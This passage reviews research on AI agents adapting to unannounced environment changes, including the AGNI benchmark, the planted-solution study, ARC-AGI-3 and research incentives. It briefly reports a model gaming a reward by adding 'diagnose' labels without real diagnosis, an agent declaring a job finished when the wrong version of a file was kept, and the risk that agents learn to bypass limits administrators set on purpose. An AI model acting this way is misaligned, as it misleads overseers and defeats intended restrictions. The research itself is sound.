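Balloch tried to combine the two approaches in a later system, the concept bottleneck world model. Part of this neural model has to represent concepts that people have named, such as whether a cup is present or whether the robot has grasped something. This is meant to let an agent update one concept without damaging the others. His example is a drone that has learned to follow cars and must now follow other drones. Ordinary retraining might erode its knowledge of roads, which it may need later. On a set of recorded robot tasks, the model identified the named concepts with 91.9%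 average accuracy.

People still have to choose these concepts and label examples of them. Balloch considers it unrealistic to expect the concepts to cover everything that matters, so the model has an additional part for whatever they leave out. A truly unfamiliar kind of object would probably be represented in that part, and the agent would have to learn about it through ordinary neural network training.

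## Do agents built on language models adapt better?

In tests on computer tasks, agents built on language models often recover from a change within a single attempt, but they still fail much more often after a change than before it. They can describe their situation in ordinary language, so designers don't need to write a vocabulary for each new world. This might help them handle changes that nobody prepared them for, as might their training text, which contains many accounts of broken tools and misleading error messages.

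### Adapting without new weights

A language model receives a piece of text, called its context, and produces a continuation. To turn the model into an agent, developers add a harness, which is software that runs a loop:

1. The harness gives the model the user's instruction and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model writes some reasoning and chooses an action, such as a terminal command.
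3. The harness carries out the action and adds the result to the record.
4. The model receives the longer record and chooses again.

In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) write the agent's policy as π_θ(· | c), where θ is the model's weights and c is its context. Experience can change the agent's behaviour by changing either one. During a task, θ usually stays fixed while c grows with every step.

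In the two-key world, an agent built on a language model might first fetch the yellow key. If the door stays shut, that failure becomes part of c, and the same weights can then produce a different action, such as fetching the blue key. The agent may need only one or two failures to adapt, whereas Balloch's PPO agent needed 1.5 million steps to recover from the swap. RL² also adapted with fixed weights, but its prior came from tasks that designers had chosen, while a language model's prior comes mostly from text.

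This kind of adaptation lasts only while the record remains in the agent's context. If the next task starts with an empty context, the agent will probably fetch the yellow key again.

### Evidence that agents see but don't use

The method works only if the model uses what enters its context. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested this by planting complete solutions where agents would come across them. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the solution was in a file called solution.sh in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps to manage things like email and calendars, it was available through a command that the help page described as returning the complete solution.

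The table shows how often three models saw the solution and how often they went on to open, run or request it.

| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | Over 90% | 6% or less |

Engländer and colleagues had another language model review the runs in which an agent saw the solution but didn't use it. The model found no case of an agent rejecting the solution because it suspected a trap. Usually the agent's reasoning didn't mention the solution. When the researchers put the solution in the user's instruction instead, the agents used it and solved many more tasks, so they were able to understand it.

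More reasoning helped agents use the solutions they saw on Terminal-Bench. One model, gpt-oss-120b, used 18% of them at low reasoning effort and 46% at high. On SWE-Bench, agents with only a basic command line used the solutions more often than agents that also had a file-editing tool. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents overlook solutions because of how they are trained. In the expert runs that models learn from, a command's output nearly always fits the expert's plan, so a model learns to look for what it expects and gets little practice at noticing anything else. They tried three kinds of extra training to correct this, including one that removed files partway through a run and later restored them, but none made agents use the solutions more often.

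A planted solution resembles a shortcut novelty because the agent's usual approach still works. An agent that overlooks a shortcut may still respond well when a command fails. The three models were also not among the strongest of 2026.

### Breaking an assumption

Singh and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the usual approach stops working. Their software, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), makes altered versions of terminal tasks in five steps:

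1. GPT-5.5, a model from OpenAI, attempts the original task eight times. AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails.
2. GPT-5.5 then reviews the attempts and lists the assumptions behind them.
3. It proposes changes that would make one assumption false. A change can affect what the agent observes, which tools it has, what it may do, or how the environment responds.
4. It builds the changed environment and writes an adapted solution. AGNI keeps the change only if the original solution now fails and the adapted one passes the same tests.
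5. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task eight times. At least one attempt must succeed, every successful attempt must show signs of adaptation, and none may try to cheat the tests.

In one task, the agent has to start a server in the background. Agents normally do this with the nohup command, but in the changed version nohup fails to launch the server, although starting it without nohup still works. In another task, the agent counts the error messages in a set of log files. The changed version stores the same text in a different encoding, so an ordinary search finds nothing. This change is harder to detect because the search returns a count of zero without reporting a problem.

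Singh and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of tasks, running each model five times per task. The table shows success rates on the first set, which has 140 pairs of original and changed tasks. The last column is the gap divided by the original success rate.

| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Adaptation gap | Share of success lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 points | 23% |
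| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 points | 34% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 points | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 points | 17% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 points | 63% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 points | 51% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 points | 63% |
| Average | 84.1% | 53.4% | 30.7 points | 37% |

Average success fell from 63.6% to 37.6% on the second set and from 56.2% to 39.8% on the third.

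The best model on the original tasks isn't always the best on the changed ones. GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but scored more than 12 points below both on the changed ones. GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4.20 also swapped places.

More reasoning often helped here too. GPT-5.4-mini solved 41.5% of the changed tasks at low effort and 61.9% at high effort. Kimi-2.6, however, did best at medium effort, with 74.7%, and dropped to 70.8% at high effort.

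### From noticing to revising

An agent may fail a changed task because it never works out what has changed, or because it can't find a good response. To separate these causes, Singh and colleagues made a third version of each task in the first set, in which the instructions state the change but not how to respond to it. Stating the change closed 71.7% of the adaptation gap on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. Most of the lost success therefore came from not knowing about the change in advance. The rest presumably reflects the difficulty of responding, including that some changed tasks are harder.

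An agent that doesn't know about a change in advance may still notice it. Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each step of the agents' attempts to show how far they got in adapting. An agent recognises a novelty when it treats some evidence of the change as unexpected, diagnoses it when it identifies what has changed, and revises its strategy when it gets past the obstacle with a new method.

| Stage reached | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
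|---|---|---|
| Recognised the novelty | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed it | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised its strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |

The two models noticed almost equally often, but Grok-4.20 failed to get any further much more often. It repeated a failed approach, or a superficial variation of it, in 41% of its attempts, compared with 10% for GPT-5.5. The models that adapted well also took about one and a half to two more steps on changed tasks, on average, while the weakest three added less than one.

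Even an agent that understands a problem may not act on it. In one task, the agent had to recover lost edits to a website, including an updated biography. In the changed environment, Git, a program that tracks versions of files, automatically reused an earlier decision to keep the old text. Kimi-2.6 recognised in two attempts that Git had kept the old biography, but it restored the new version in only one. In the other, it accepted Git's report that the conflict was resolved and declared the job finished.

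Agents also succeeded more often when they diagnosed the change before revising their strategy. GPT-5.5 completed the task 96% of the time when it revised after a diagnosis and 68% when it revised without one. For Grok-4.20 the figures were 64% and 20%. Such a diagnosis is more useful than the categories SAIL-ON required, because an agent that knows nohup is blocked can immediately try starting the server without it. But these figures only show a correlation, and some changes may be easy both to diagnose and to overcome. GPT-5.5 also judged all the attempts, including its own.

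Some of the obstacles resemble restrictions an administrator might have set on purpose, such as a setting that stops a computer from looking for new software packages. An agent that gets better at removing such obstacles may also get better at bypassing limits its users meant it to respect.

### How much of the gap comes from the test

Part of the gap comes from how AGNI selects changes. It keeps a change only if the change breaks the original solution and GPT-5.5 never succeeded without adapting, which excludes harmless changes. Singh and colleagues also sampled the final pairs to cover low, medium and high difficulty, and a different mix would have given a different average. The 30.7 points therefore reflect changes chosen to matter, and can't be used to estimate how much an ordinary software update would lower performance.

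The rules may also favour GPT-5.5, because they exclude any change that it could never overcome but can keep one that defeats every other model. They could also put GPT-5.5 at a disadvantage, because other models may not share the assumptions it made. Singh and colleagues found that this disadvantage was probably small. All the models used the affected part of the environment in more than 90% of their attempts, and at most 2.7% of their successes avoided it. It is unclear how much GPT-5.5 gained overall, but Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did about as well as GPT-5.5 on the changed tasks in the first set.

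GPT-5.4-mini may have been at a disadvantage because Singh and colleagues used its results, along with those of a weaker model, to sort the pairs by difficulty. Deliberately including pairs that GPT-5.4-mini did poorly on could have widened its gap, so its fall in the ranking is less convincing than the reversal between GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4.20.

The models also ran at different levels of reasoning effort. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini used high effort, GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi-2.6 used their default settings, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Grok-4.20 used no extended reasoning. These differences make it hard to compare the models themselves, but they don't explain the reversals, because in each case the model that moved ahead after the change used less reasoning than the one it overtook.

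The gap in percentage points can understate the relative loss when initial success was low. On the third set, Mistral-Large-3 had a gap of 14.3 points from a starting rate of 21.1%, so it lost about two thirds of its success. GPT-5.4-mini's gap was twice as large, but it lost less than 40% of its success.

### Training on changed environments

Singh and colleagues also tried to train better adapters, mainly using Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Their main method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several attempts at the same task, then makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. They compared it with ECHO, which also trains the model to predict what the terminal will display.

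The table shows results on the first test set, whose tasks the models had not trained on. Every trained model used either two versions each of 4,000 tasks or 8,000 different tasks, so the amount of training data was the same.

| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Adaptation gap | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 points | 20% |
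| GRPO, original environments only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 points | 20% |
| ECHO, original environments only | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 points | 38% |
| GRPO, half the tasks in changed environments | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 points | 49% |
| GRPO, every task in both versions | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 points | 49% |
| As above, with the model labelling its actions | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 points | 59% |

Ordinary GRPO raised success on the changed tasks, although the gap between them and the original tasks widened from 29.2 to 45.8 points. The model's success rate on the changed tasks was about a fifth of its rate on the original tasks both before and after training, so training improved its performance without making it more robust to the changes.

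Adding changed environments more than doubled success on the changed tasks and hardly affected the original ones. ECHO achieved almost as much without changed environments. Learning to predict the terminal's output may help a model detect when the output is wrong, although Singh and colleagues didn't establish that this was the reason.

The last row adds a requirement that the model state, before each action, whether it is executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Directly rewarding some of these labels was less successful. After a failure, one scheme rewarded the model for trying new fixes if it had also used a "diagnose" or "revise" label. The model then used those labels soon after 88% of its failures, up from 32%, but more of its commands failed, and its success on changed tasks fell to 25.1%. The scheme could check the label and the commands but not whether the diagnosis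 was correct.

AGNI produced both the training and test changes, so the improvement may depend partly on familiarity with the kinds of change that GPT-5.5 tends to generate. Similarly, an agent trained on many Procgen levels does well on new levels from the same generator. The gains were much smaller in absolute terms on the second, harder set of tasks, where success after a change rose from 2.7% to at most 5.0% in the comparison of training data.

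### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether agents can learn without instructions. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), the agent sees one or more grids of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of available actions, and has to find out by playing what the objects are, what the actions do and how to complete a level.

The score depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with people playing for the first time. As *VISTA* (2026) explains, a completed level earns full credit if the agent matches the human number of actions and less if it takes more. The agent can earn slightly over 100% by taking fewer. An unfinished level earns nothing, and later levels count for more.

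Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark rose quickly. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the benchmark in March, reports that people could reliably solve its games, while AI systems struggled to do so consistently without a lot of help from external software. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 later scored 30.2%, beating the previous record of 7.8%, set by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

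The two harnesses differ in what information the model retains. With the Standard harness, the model must choose what to write in the notes it carries forward. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress the conversation when it gets long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
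| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. Astra did far better with no extended reasoning on the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort on the Standard harness. The weights and the games were the same, so an agent's ability to adapt in context evidently depends on the software around the model as well as the model itself.

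The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies because it gives them all the same simple interface. The Provider Adapter better indicates what a customer could achieve with OpenAI's own tools. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The comparable figure for Astra, also from the Standard harness, is 62.7%.

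Astra also needed little experience. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. They came from a group of about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that current language-model agents don't explore out of curiosity, because they vary their actions without updating a predictive model of their environment. Astra's behaviour in ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against a strong version of this claim. Astra kept notes on objects, rules and plans in a compact notation of its own. With a third harness that let it run code, it wrote programs to represent each game and search for solutions. In a maze game with moving guards, one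 of these programs compared its predictions with what happened. HYDRA and Coltrane also correct an explicit model, but Astra chose the vocabulary itself.

Learning a new environment is easier in one respect than adapting to a changed one. An agent that enters an ARC-AGI-3 game knows that it doesn't know the rules, so it has no reason to trust an old strategy and no change to detect. In the two-key world, it would be like an agent that reaches the door for the first time and tries both keys. An agent that has to adapt has already opened the door many times with the yellow key, and must work out that something it learned is no longer true.

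Later levels of a game introduce new objects and constraints, so the agent has to extend what it has learned. But the underlying mechanics carry over, and the start of a new level is a cue to look for something new. The rules are also deterministic, so a single failure can be conclusive. A closer test of novelty adaptation would be to change the effect of a familiar action halfway through a level, after Astra has mastered the game. Astra's results suggest that it might recover quickly once it noticed the change, but Singh and colleagues' results show that weaker models often get stuck after noticing.

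The public games may be poor evidence even of exploration. *Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026) claims that simple strategies, such as repeating one action, can get through all 25. Astra's headline scores come from the Semi-Private set, so this criticism doesn't directly apply to them.

### Keeping lessons for the next task

Many deployed agents work in the same environment for a long time, such as one company's database, and could save effort by remembering earlier tasks. Mirtaheri and colleagues compared three ways to do this: keeping past attempts in the context, updating the weights, and doing both. They tested Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks from four environments, ordering the tasks randomly within each environment. They scored the agent's first 16 attempts at each task before it could learn from them, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks.

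The agent adapted in context by receiving records of its past attempts along with each new task. For adaptation in its weights, GRPO trained a small set of additional weights. The table shows average success rates. The last two columns use the rule that performed best overall for choosing past attempts.

| Environment | No adaptation | Weights only | Context only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in one software project | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
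| Managing files in simulated apps | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| Measuring temperatures in a simulated laboratory | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| Correcting queries to a financial database | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Average | 28.8% | 37.0% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

Context accounted for most of the gain. The further 2.2 points from GRPO could be due to chance, but GRPO raised the average under all four rules for choosing past attempts, by 1.1 to 6.3 points. Updating the weights doesn't always help, though. Another method of doing so, SDPO, trains the model to imitate the choices it makes when given extra information about the outcome. On its own, SDPO reduced average success to 27.1%.

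Agents that kept past attempts in context spent less time looking up how the environment worked, but they also checked their work less. In the database tasks, they increasingly submitted an answer without first running a query to test it. Another task was to divide a $119 electricity bill equally among four people. In one attempt, the context-only agent asked each roommate for $31.25 and finished without checking. The agent that also used GRPO calculated the correct share, $29.75, and checked its requests before finishing. It succeeded in all 16 attempts, compared with 10 for the context-only agent. GRPO seems to restore some of the checks that memory makes an agent skip, although Mirtaheri and colleagues did not show that these checks caused the higher success rate.

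Their experiment covers one fairly small model, and a real agent would rarely get 16 graded attempts at every task. More important for novelty, the environment's rules stayed the same across tasks. The best rule for choosing past attempts kept only successful ones and stopped adding them once the allotted space was full. That works well when old successes remain a good guide. After a key swap, however, old successes could fill the context and leave no room for a new one with the blue key, as in an outdated replay buffer. A rule that discards the oldest attempts would do worse at first in a stable world but could eventually remove the misleading attempts.

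GRPO might not correct the problem either, because it learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same task. If the agent's memories led it to fetch the yellow key in all 16 attempts, every attempt would fail with the same reward, and GRPO would have no differences to learn from.

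## Why has adaptation received less attention than in-distribution performance?

Researchers often describe adaptation to novelty as neglected, but the evidence is limited to their impressions and a few partial counts. There seems to be no full published count comparing how many papers test agents after an unannounced change with how many test them only in familiar conditions.

### How much research is there?

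In his thesis, Balloch calls test-time adaptation in interactive settings "a mostly unstudied area" and says that most research on such adaptation leaves out sequential decisions. In the earlier paper that introduced NovGrid, Balloch and colleagues mentioned only "a small amount of research" on how agents might adapt better. Liu and colleagues, who developed TT-VLA, describe test-time adaptation as "largely underexplored" for the kind of robot they study. These researchers all know the field, but their impressions are weak evidence because a gap in the literature helps justify a new paper.

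Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, argue that adapting to unexpected changes is a critical goal for AI. They want systems to be antifragile, meaning that they get better at handling disruptions by going through them, as an immune system does. SAIL-ON could not have measured antifragility because its evaluators reset every agent after each trial. Their argument is about how much the problem matters, and in making it they say little about how many people work on it.

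*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lists 55 environments in which researchers can test an agent under conditions that differ from training, and records what can vary in each one.

| What can vary | Number of environments | Number that vary only this |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state, such as the layout of a level | 42 | 9 |
| Observations, such as colours or camera angles | 29 | 10 |
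| The reward | 20 | 0 |
| Dynamics, meaning the effects of actions | 19 | 1 |

Most of the environments vary several things at once, so the middle column adds up to more than 55. The key swap is a change in dynamics, which is the least common type. Kirk and colleagues explain that layouts and appearances are usually easier to vary than dynamics, because a simulator with adjustable physics takes more work to build.

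This count shows that researchers had many ways to test agents outside their training conditions by the time of the survey. It doesn't measure how often they used them, because an obscure environment counts as much as a popular one. It also includes tests that don't allow the agent to train after the change, so it is better evidence about robustness than about adaptation.

Holder and colleagues report that a 2022 symposium on designing AI for open worlds included 22 papers. This suggests that the novelty research community is small, although the count leaves out anyone who works on the same problem under another name.

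### Training and testing in the same environment

Researchers normally test image classifiers on pictures held out of training. But Kirk and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning researchers who use standard benchmarks such as Atari usually test a policy in exactly the same environment where it trained.

Scoring agents in their training environment made more sense when the custom began. Reinforcement learning research historically concentrated on agents that learn continuously in a single environment, where generalisation meant coping with unfamiliar states. If an agent never stops learning, its score during learning is the right measure. That score is misleading when developers train a policy, fix its weights and deploy it in a different environment.

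Researchers have long known that agents can overfit to particular environments, so ignorance can't be the main reason they kept testing on fixed ones. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a 2009 paper in which Whiteson and colleagues criticised this overfitting and proposed testing on varied versions of the environments.

Incentives better explain why adaptation has received less attention. According to *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the research community uses familiar environments to "gatekeep new algorithms". A new method must clearly outperform a growing list of older ones in these environments, and researchers overfit to the environments for ever smaller gains. A researcher who changes the environment can't compare the new score with the published ones and must rerun all the older methods.

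Research on cooperating agents shows how quickly one benchmark can become dominant. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge came out in 2019, and by 2022 only one other environment rivalled it in use. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) notes that many papers use the same few StarCraft maps, and raises the possibility that the whole field has overfitted to them.

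Careful testing also takes a lot of computing time. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, conclude that rigorous benchmark comparisons will often take a prohibitive amount. Novelties multiply the number of runs. If a researcher compares five methods and trains each one ten times, that takes 50 runs, and testing every trained agent on each of NovGrid's 11 novelties adds another 550. Some of Balloch's agents also needed more than a million steps to adapt to a single change. Computing time may be one reason why several results on novelty adaptation, including WorldCloner's, are averages over only three runs.

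Testing under fixed conditions does have scientific value, because when two agents face the same environment, a difference between their scores must come from the agents or from chance. The custom of keeping conditions fixed has loosened since benchmarks such as Procgen began to test agents on unseen levels. Kirk and colleagues would like such tests to become standard throughout reinforcement learning.

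However, tests on unseen examples can miss fragility, even when the results look like excellent generalisation. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found that language models trained with reinforcement learning on a benchmark's training set scored almost the same on its test set as models trained directly on that test set. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning improved a model's success on unseen tasks while widening its adaptation gap.

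### Tests that reviewers cannot check

Novelty research is harder to peer review when its tests depend on secret novelties, as SAIL-ON's did. Reviewers can't easily verify the results, whereas they can rerun an agent on a public benchmark.

Keeping test novelties secret from an agent's designers also requires extra people. More than a third of SAIL-ON's teams worked on testing. A doctoral student who designs an agent alone would already know about any novelties she created to test it, and few universities would pay a second group to create them.

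The organisers of the Science Birds competition published their novelties after the test. This lets reviewers inspect them, but someone then has to invent new ones for the next test. Goel and colleagues add that the space of possible novelties is unbounded and that researchers disagree about what novelty means. Even a well-run hidden test therefore covers only what one group considers novel.

Balloch knew all the novelties in his experiments and still published the results, as most researchers in the field do. The lack of secrecy therefore probably hasn't prevented much research, though it makes such results less convincing.

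### When retraining is cheaper

Many companies can reasonably retrain their models offline instead of using agents that adapt by themselves. Balloch describes offline retraining as often the simplest response to changing data, and gives the example of recommender systems, which operators retrain once performance has dropped far enough.

An invented example shows when this makes economic sense. A company operates 1,000 delivery robots, and a change in their environment costs it $10 per robot per day in lost work. The company can collect data, retrain the policy centrally and check the result for $50,000, which takes 20 days. Alternatively, each robot can adapt by itself in two days, but the company must then spend $500 checking each new policy.

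| | Central retraining | Each robot adapts by itself |
|---|---|---|
| The change affects all 1,000 robots | $250,000 | $520,000 |
| The change affects one robot | $50,200 | $520 |

Retraining is cheaper when the whole fleet faces the same change, because the company can divide the cost of training and checking among all the robots, but adaptation is cheaper when the change is local, such as a damaged wheel. The cost of checking matters most in this example. If it fell below $230 per robot, adaptation would be cheaper even when the change affects the whole fleet.

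Kirk and colleagues expect developers to verify or audit a policy, at considerable expense, before deploying it in high-stakes settings. Developers would probably have to repeat this work after every update, so a single policy that performs well without further learning has an advantage.

Retraining is less attractive when time is short, because the agents keep performing badly until it is finished. Balloch adds that the company must decide how large a drop in performance justifies retraining, and that it can't always take a robot out of service. Adaptation would therefore be most useful to companies when a change is urgent or affects only one machine. Companies may have few adaptive systems today partly because they avoid deploying agents in those conditions.

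### The risk of learning on the job

Developers also have safety reasons to stop an agent from learning after deployment. Kirk and colleagues say that current deep reinforcement learning methods often aren't safe or efficient enough to learn in the real world without extensive training beforehand. An agent that updates its weights may forget something important or learn a dangerous habit, and a developer who has tested only the original version may not notice the change until it causes a problem.

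Most deployed deep learning models therefore don't learn at all. Balloch cites AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. After it had played only a handful of games against people, a professional known as MaNa found a strategy it couldn't counter. As with KataGo, its designers had not built it to learn from such a defeat.

But switching off learning doesn't remove the risk. A fixed policy is tested before deployment in the old environment, and the results may be a poor guide to its behaviour in the new one. Kirk and colleagues accept that deployed agents may continue to learn, but argue that such an agent must still perform reasonably well from the start. They regard research on fixed policies as mostly complementary to research on continual learning.

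Some methods limit what can change during deployment. In SCOUT, the robot-arm method by Li and colleagues, only the robot's belief about an object changes, so a tester could run the policy with many different beliefs beforehand and look for dangerous behaviour. This would be harder with an agent that can change all its weights. If checking takes up much of the effort of adaptation, such methods may be more useful to companies than their success rates alone suggest.

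### Funding from one programme

Much of the research that uses the word "novelty" depended on SAIL-ON, which ended in 2023. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* later published an eight-paper special issue on open-world AI. Four papers deal with agents that act in a changing environment, and all four came from SAIL-ON teams. The rest concern image classification, visual question answering and predictions about transport.

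The programme's share of the special issue is probably larger than its share of the field. Four researchers wrote the issue's introduction, including Ted Senator, who managed SAIL-ON for DARPA, and Bryan Loyall, whose team built the Coltrane agent. The programme's researchers would have been natural contributors.

DARPA has also funded related work, including the Lifelong Learning Machines and Shared-Experience Lifelong Learning programmes that Holder and colleagues mention. Determining whether support for novelty research fell or moved elsewhere when SAIL-ON ended would require spending figures for the years before and after 2023.

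### One problem under many names

The number of papers found also depends on the search terms. Balloch treats "online task transfer" and "novelty adaptation" as names for online test-time adaptation, and Holder and colleagues add "open-environment machine learning". "Open world" can describe either an agent in a changing environment or an image classifier shown an unknown kind of animal.

Some researchers have worked on the problem without knowing about the novelty literature. Balloch and colleagues give the example of a 2021 study of adaptation to "hidden" domain shifts. Novelty researchers could likewise overlook a separate line of research that grew out of image classification. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to Sun and colleagues, who proposed test-time training in 2020. Before their network classified an unfamiliar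 image, they updated its weights by training it on a task that needs no label, such as predicting how far the image had been rotated. In 2021, Hansen and colleagues applied the idea to agents in a method called Policy Adaptation during Deployment (PAD). It improved performance under changed conditions in simulation and helped transfer robot policies from simulation to reality.

Kirk and colleagues include PAD in their survey of zero-shot generalisation because it adapts within a single test episode. They also include RMA and VariBAD. Someone counting adaptation research would miss all three methods if they classed every paper on zero-shot generalisation as robustness research, and probably also if they searched only for "novelty".

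A split literature can make research on adaptation look scarcer than it is. It may also waste effort if researchers solve the same problem twice or compare their methods only with others from their own group.

### What the larger fields cover

The claim that adaptation has been neglected is open to dispute, because several large fields study how agents cope with new conditions. Kirk and colleagues cite separate surveys of continual reinforcement learning, sim-to-real transfer, transfer learning and robust reinforcement learning. According to *Building2Building* (2026), researchers have studied generalisation extensively in video games and robotics for a decade but have neglected other applications. Balloch himself acknowledges "a strong history of prior work" on similar problems.

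Researchers also have a practical reason to study adaptation. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis, notes that many see differences between training and deployment as a major reason reinforcement learning agents are not more widely used. An obstacle this obvious has probably received at least some attention.

However, the neighbouring fields usually study an easier version of the problem or a different question. The table combines distinctions from Balloch, Balloch and colleagues, and Kirk and colleagues.

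| Field | What researchers usually study | Difference from novelty adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Sim-to-real transfer | Moving a policy from a simulator to a real robot | Developers know the new conditions in advance, allow time for retraining, or both |
| Meta-reinforcement learning | Learning a new task quickly, usually over several episodes | The agent trains specifically for this, on a range of tasks |
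| Continual learning | Learning a series of tasks | The agent usually knows when the task changes, and must keep its old skills |
| Zero-shot generalisation | Performance in unseen conditions | The agent gets no further training there |

Test-time adaptation comes closer to novelty adaptation, and new work on it appeared in 2025 and 2026. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (2026) covers robots that must adjust to altered friction, a different load or rocky ground without a reward signal. *FAR* (2026), which covers robots that retry after failing, cites recent work on test-time adaptation in language-model agents, navigation and vision-language-action models.

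Some of this work involves no sudden change. In *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* (2025), an agent may explore an unfamiliar environment before it receives a task, so nothing it had learned has stopped working. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) describes an agent that updates itself after every task it finishes with a person, which is closer to learning on the job than to recovering from an assumption that no longer holds.

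How neglected adaptation appears depends on which research is counted. Research on unfamiliar conditions in general has received a great deal of attention. There is probably much less work in which an agent must first master an environment, then face an unannounced change and learn to cope with it, though this is a judgement made without a proper count.

Counting the papers on adaptation would not be difficult. Researchers could take a random sample of each year's papers on agents from the main conferences and record whether the environment changed after training, whether the agent knew about the change, and whether it could learn afterwards. This would include relevant papers whatever term they use for adaptation, and show whether their share is growing.

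### Neglected or difficult?

Adaptation might lag because few people have worked on it, or because it is harder than doing well in familiar conditions. Both may be true, and difficulty can itself cause neglect if researchers prefer problems on which they can publish progress. Even a reliable count of papers would therefore not explain why agents do worse after a change.

Some loss is unavoidable, since an agent needs time to find out what has changed. In the two-key world, one failure with the yellow key could be enough to reveal the swap, yet Balloch's PPO agent needed 1.5 million steps to adapt. A difference that large must come from the way the agent learns, which better methods might improve, rather than from a lack of information after the swap.

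Singh and colleagues' training experiment offers some evidence that adaptation has been neglected. Replacing half the training environments with changed ones more than doubled their model's success after a change. This remedy is simple, so its large effect suggests that developers had not tried very hard to improve adaptation. But the model's success still fell by about half when the environment changed, so the remedy was far from complete.

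SAIL-ON provides evidence that adapting to novelty is difficult. Ten teams worked on the problem during the four-year programme, and people still outperformed agents on NovPhy's physics novelties. This evidence is also weak, because nobody knows how much the same teams would have achieved in that time on an ordinary benchmark.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose rapidly after its release in March 2026, but the rise is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The benchmark may have drawn attention to a neglected skill, or the models may have improved generally.

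A controlled comparison would better show whether adaptation lags because it has been neglected or because it is harder. Researchers could choose two sets of tasks on which current agents succeed equally often, say 40% of the time. One set would be difficult but familiar, and the other would be easy until a hidden change. Comparable teams would then get the same time and computing power to improve the agents on each set, and evaluators would test the agents on new tasks of each kind. If success rose equally fast on both sets, neglect would be the better explanation for the lag. If it rose much more slowly on the changed tasks, adaptation would probably be harder, at least for current methods.

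The answer may differ between kinds of novelty, so it would be important to repeat the comparison with several. For example, agents could improve quickly at handling failed commands but hardly at all at finding shortcuts.
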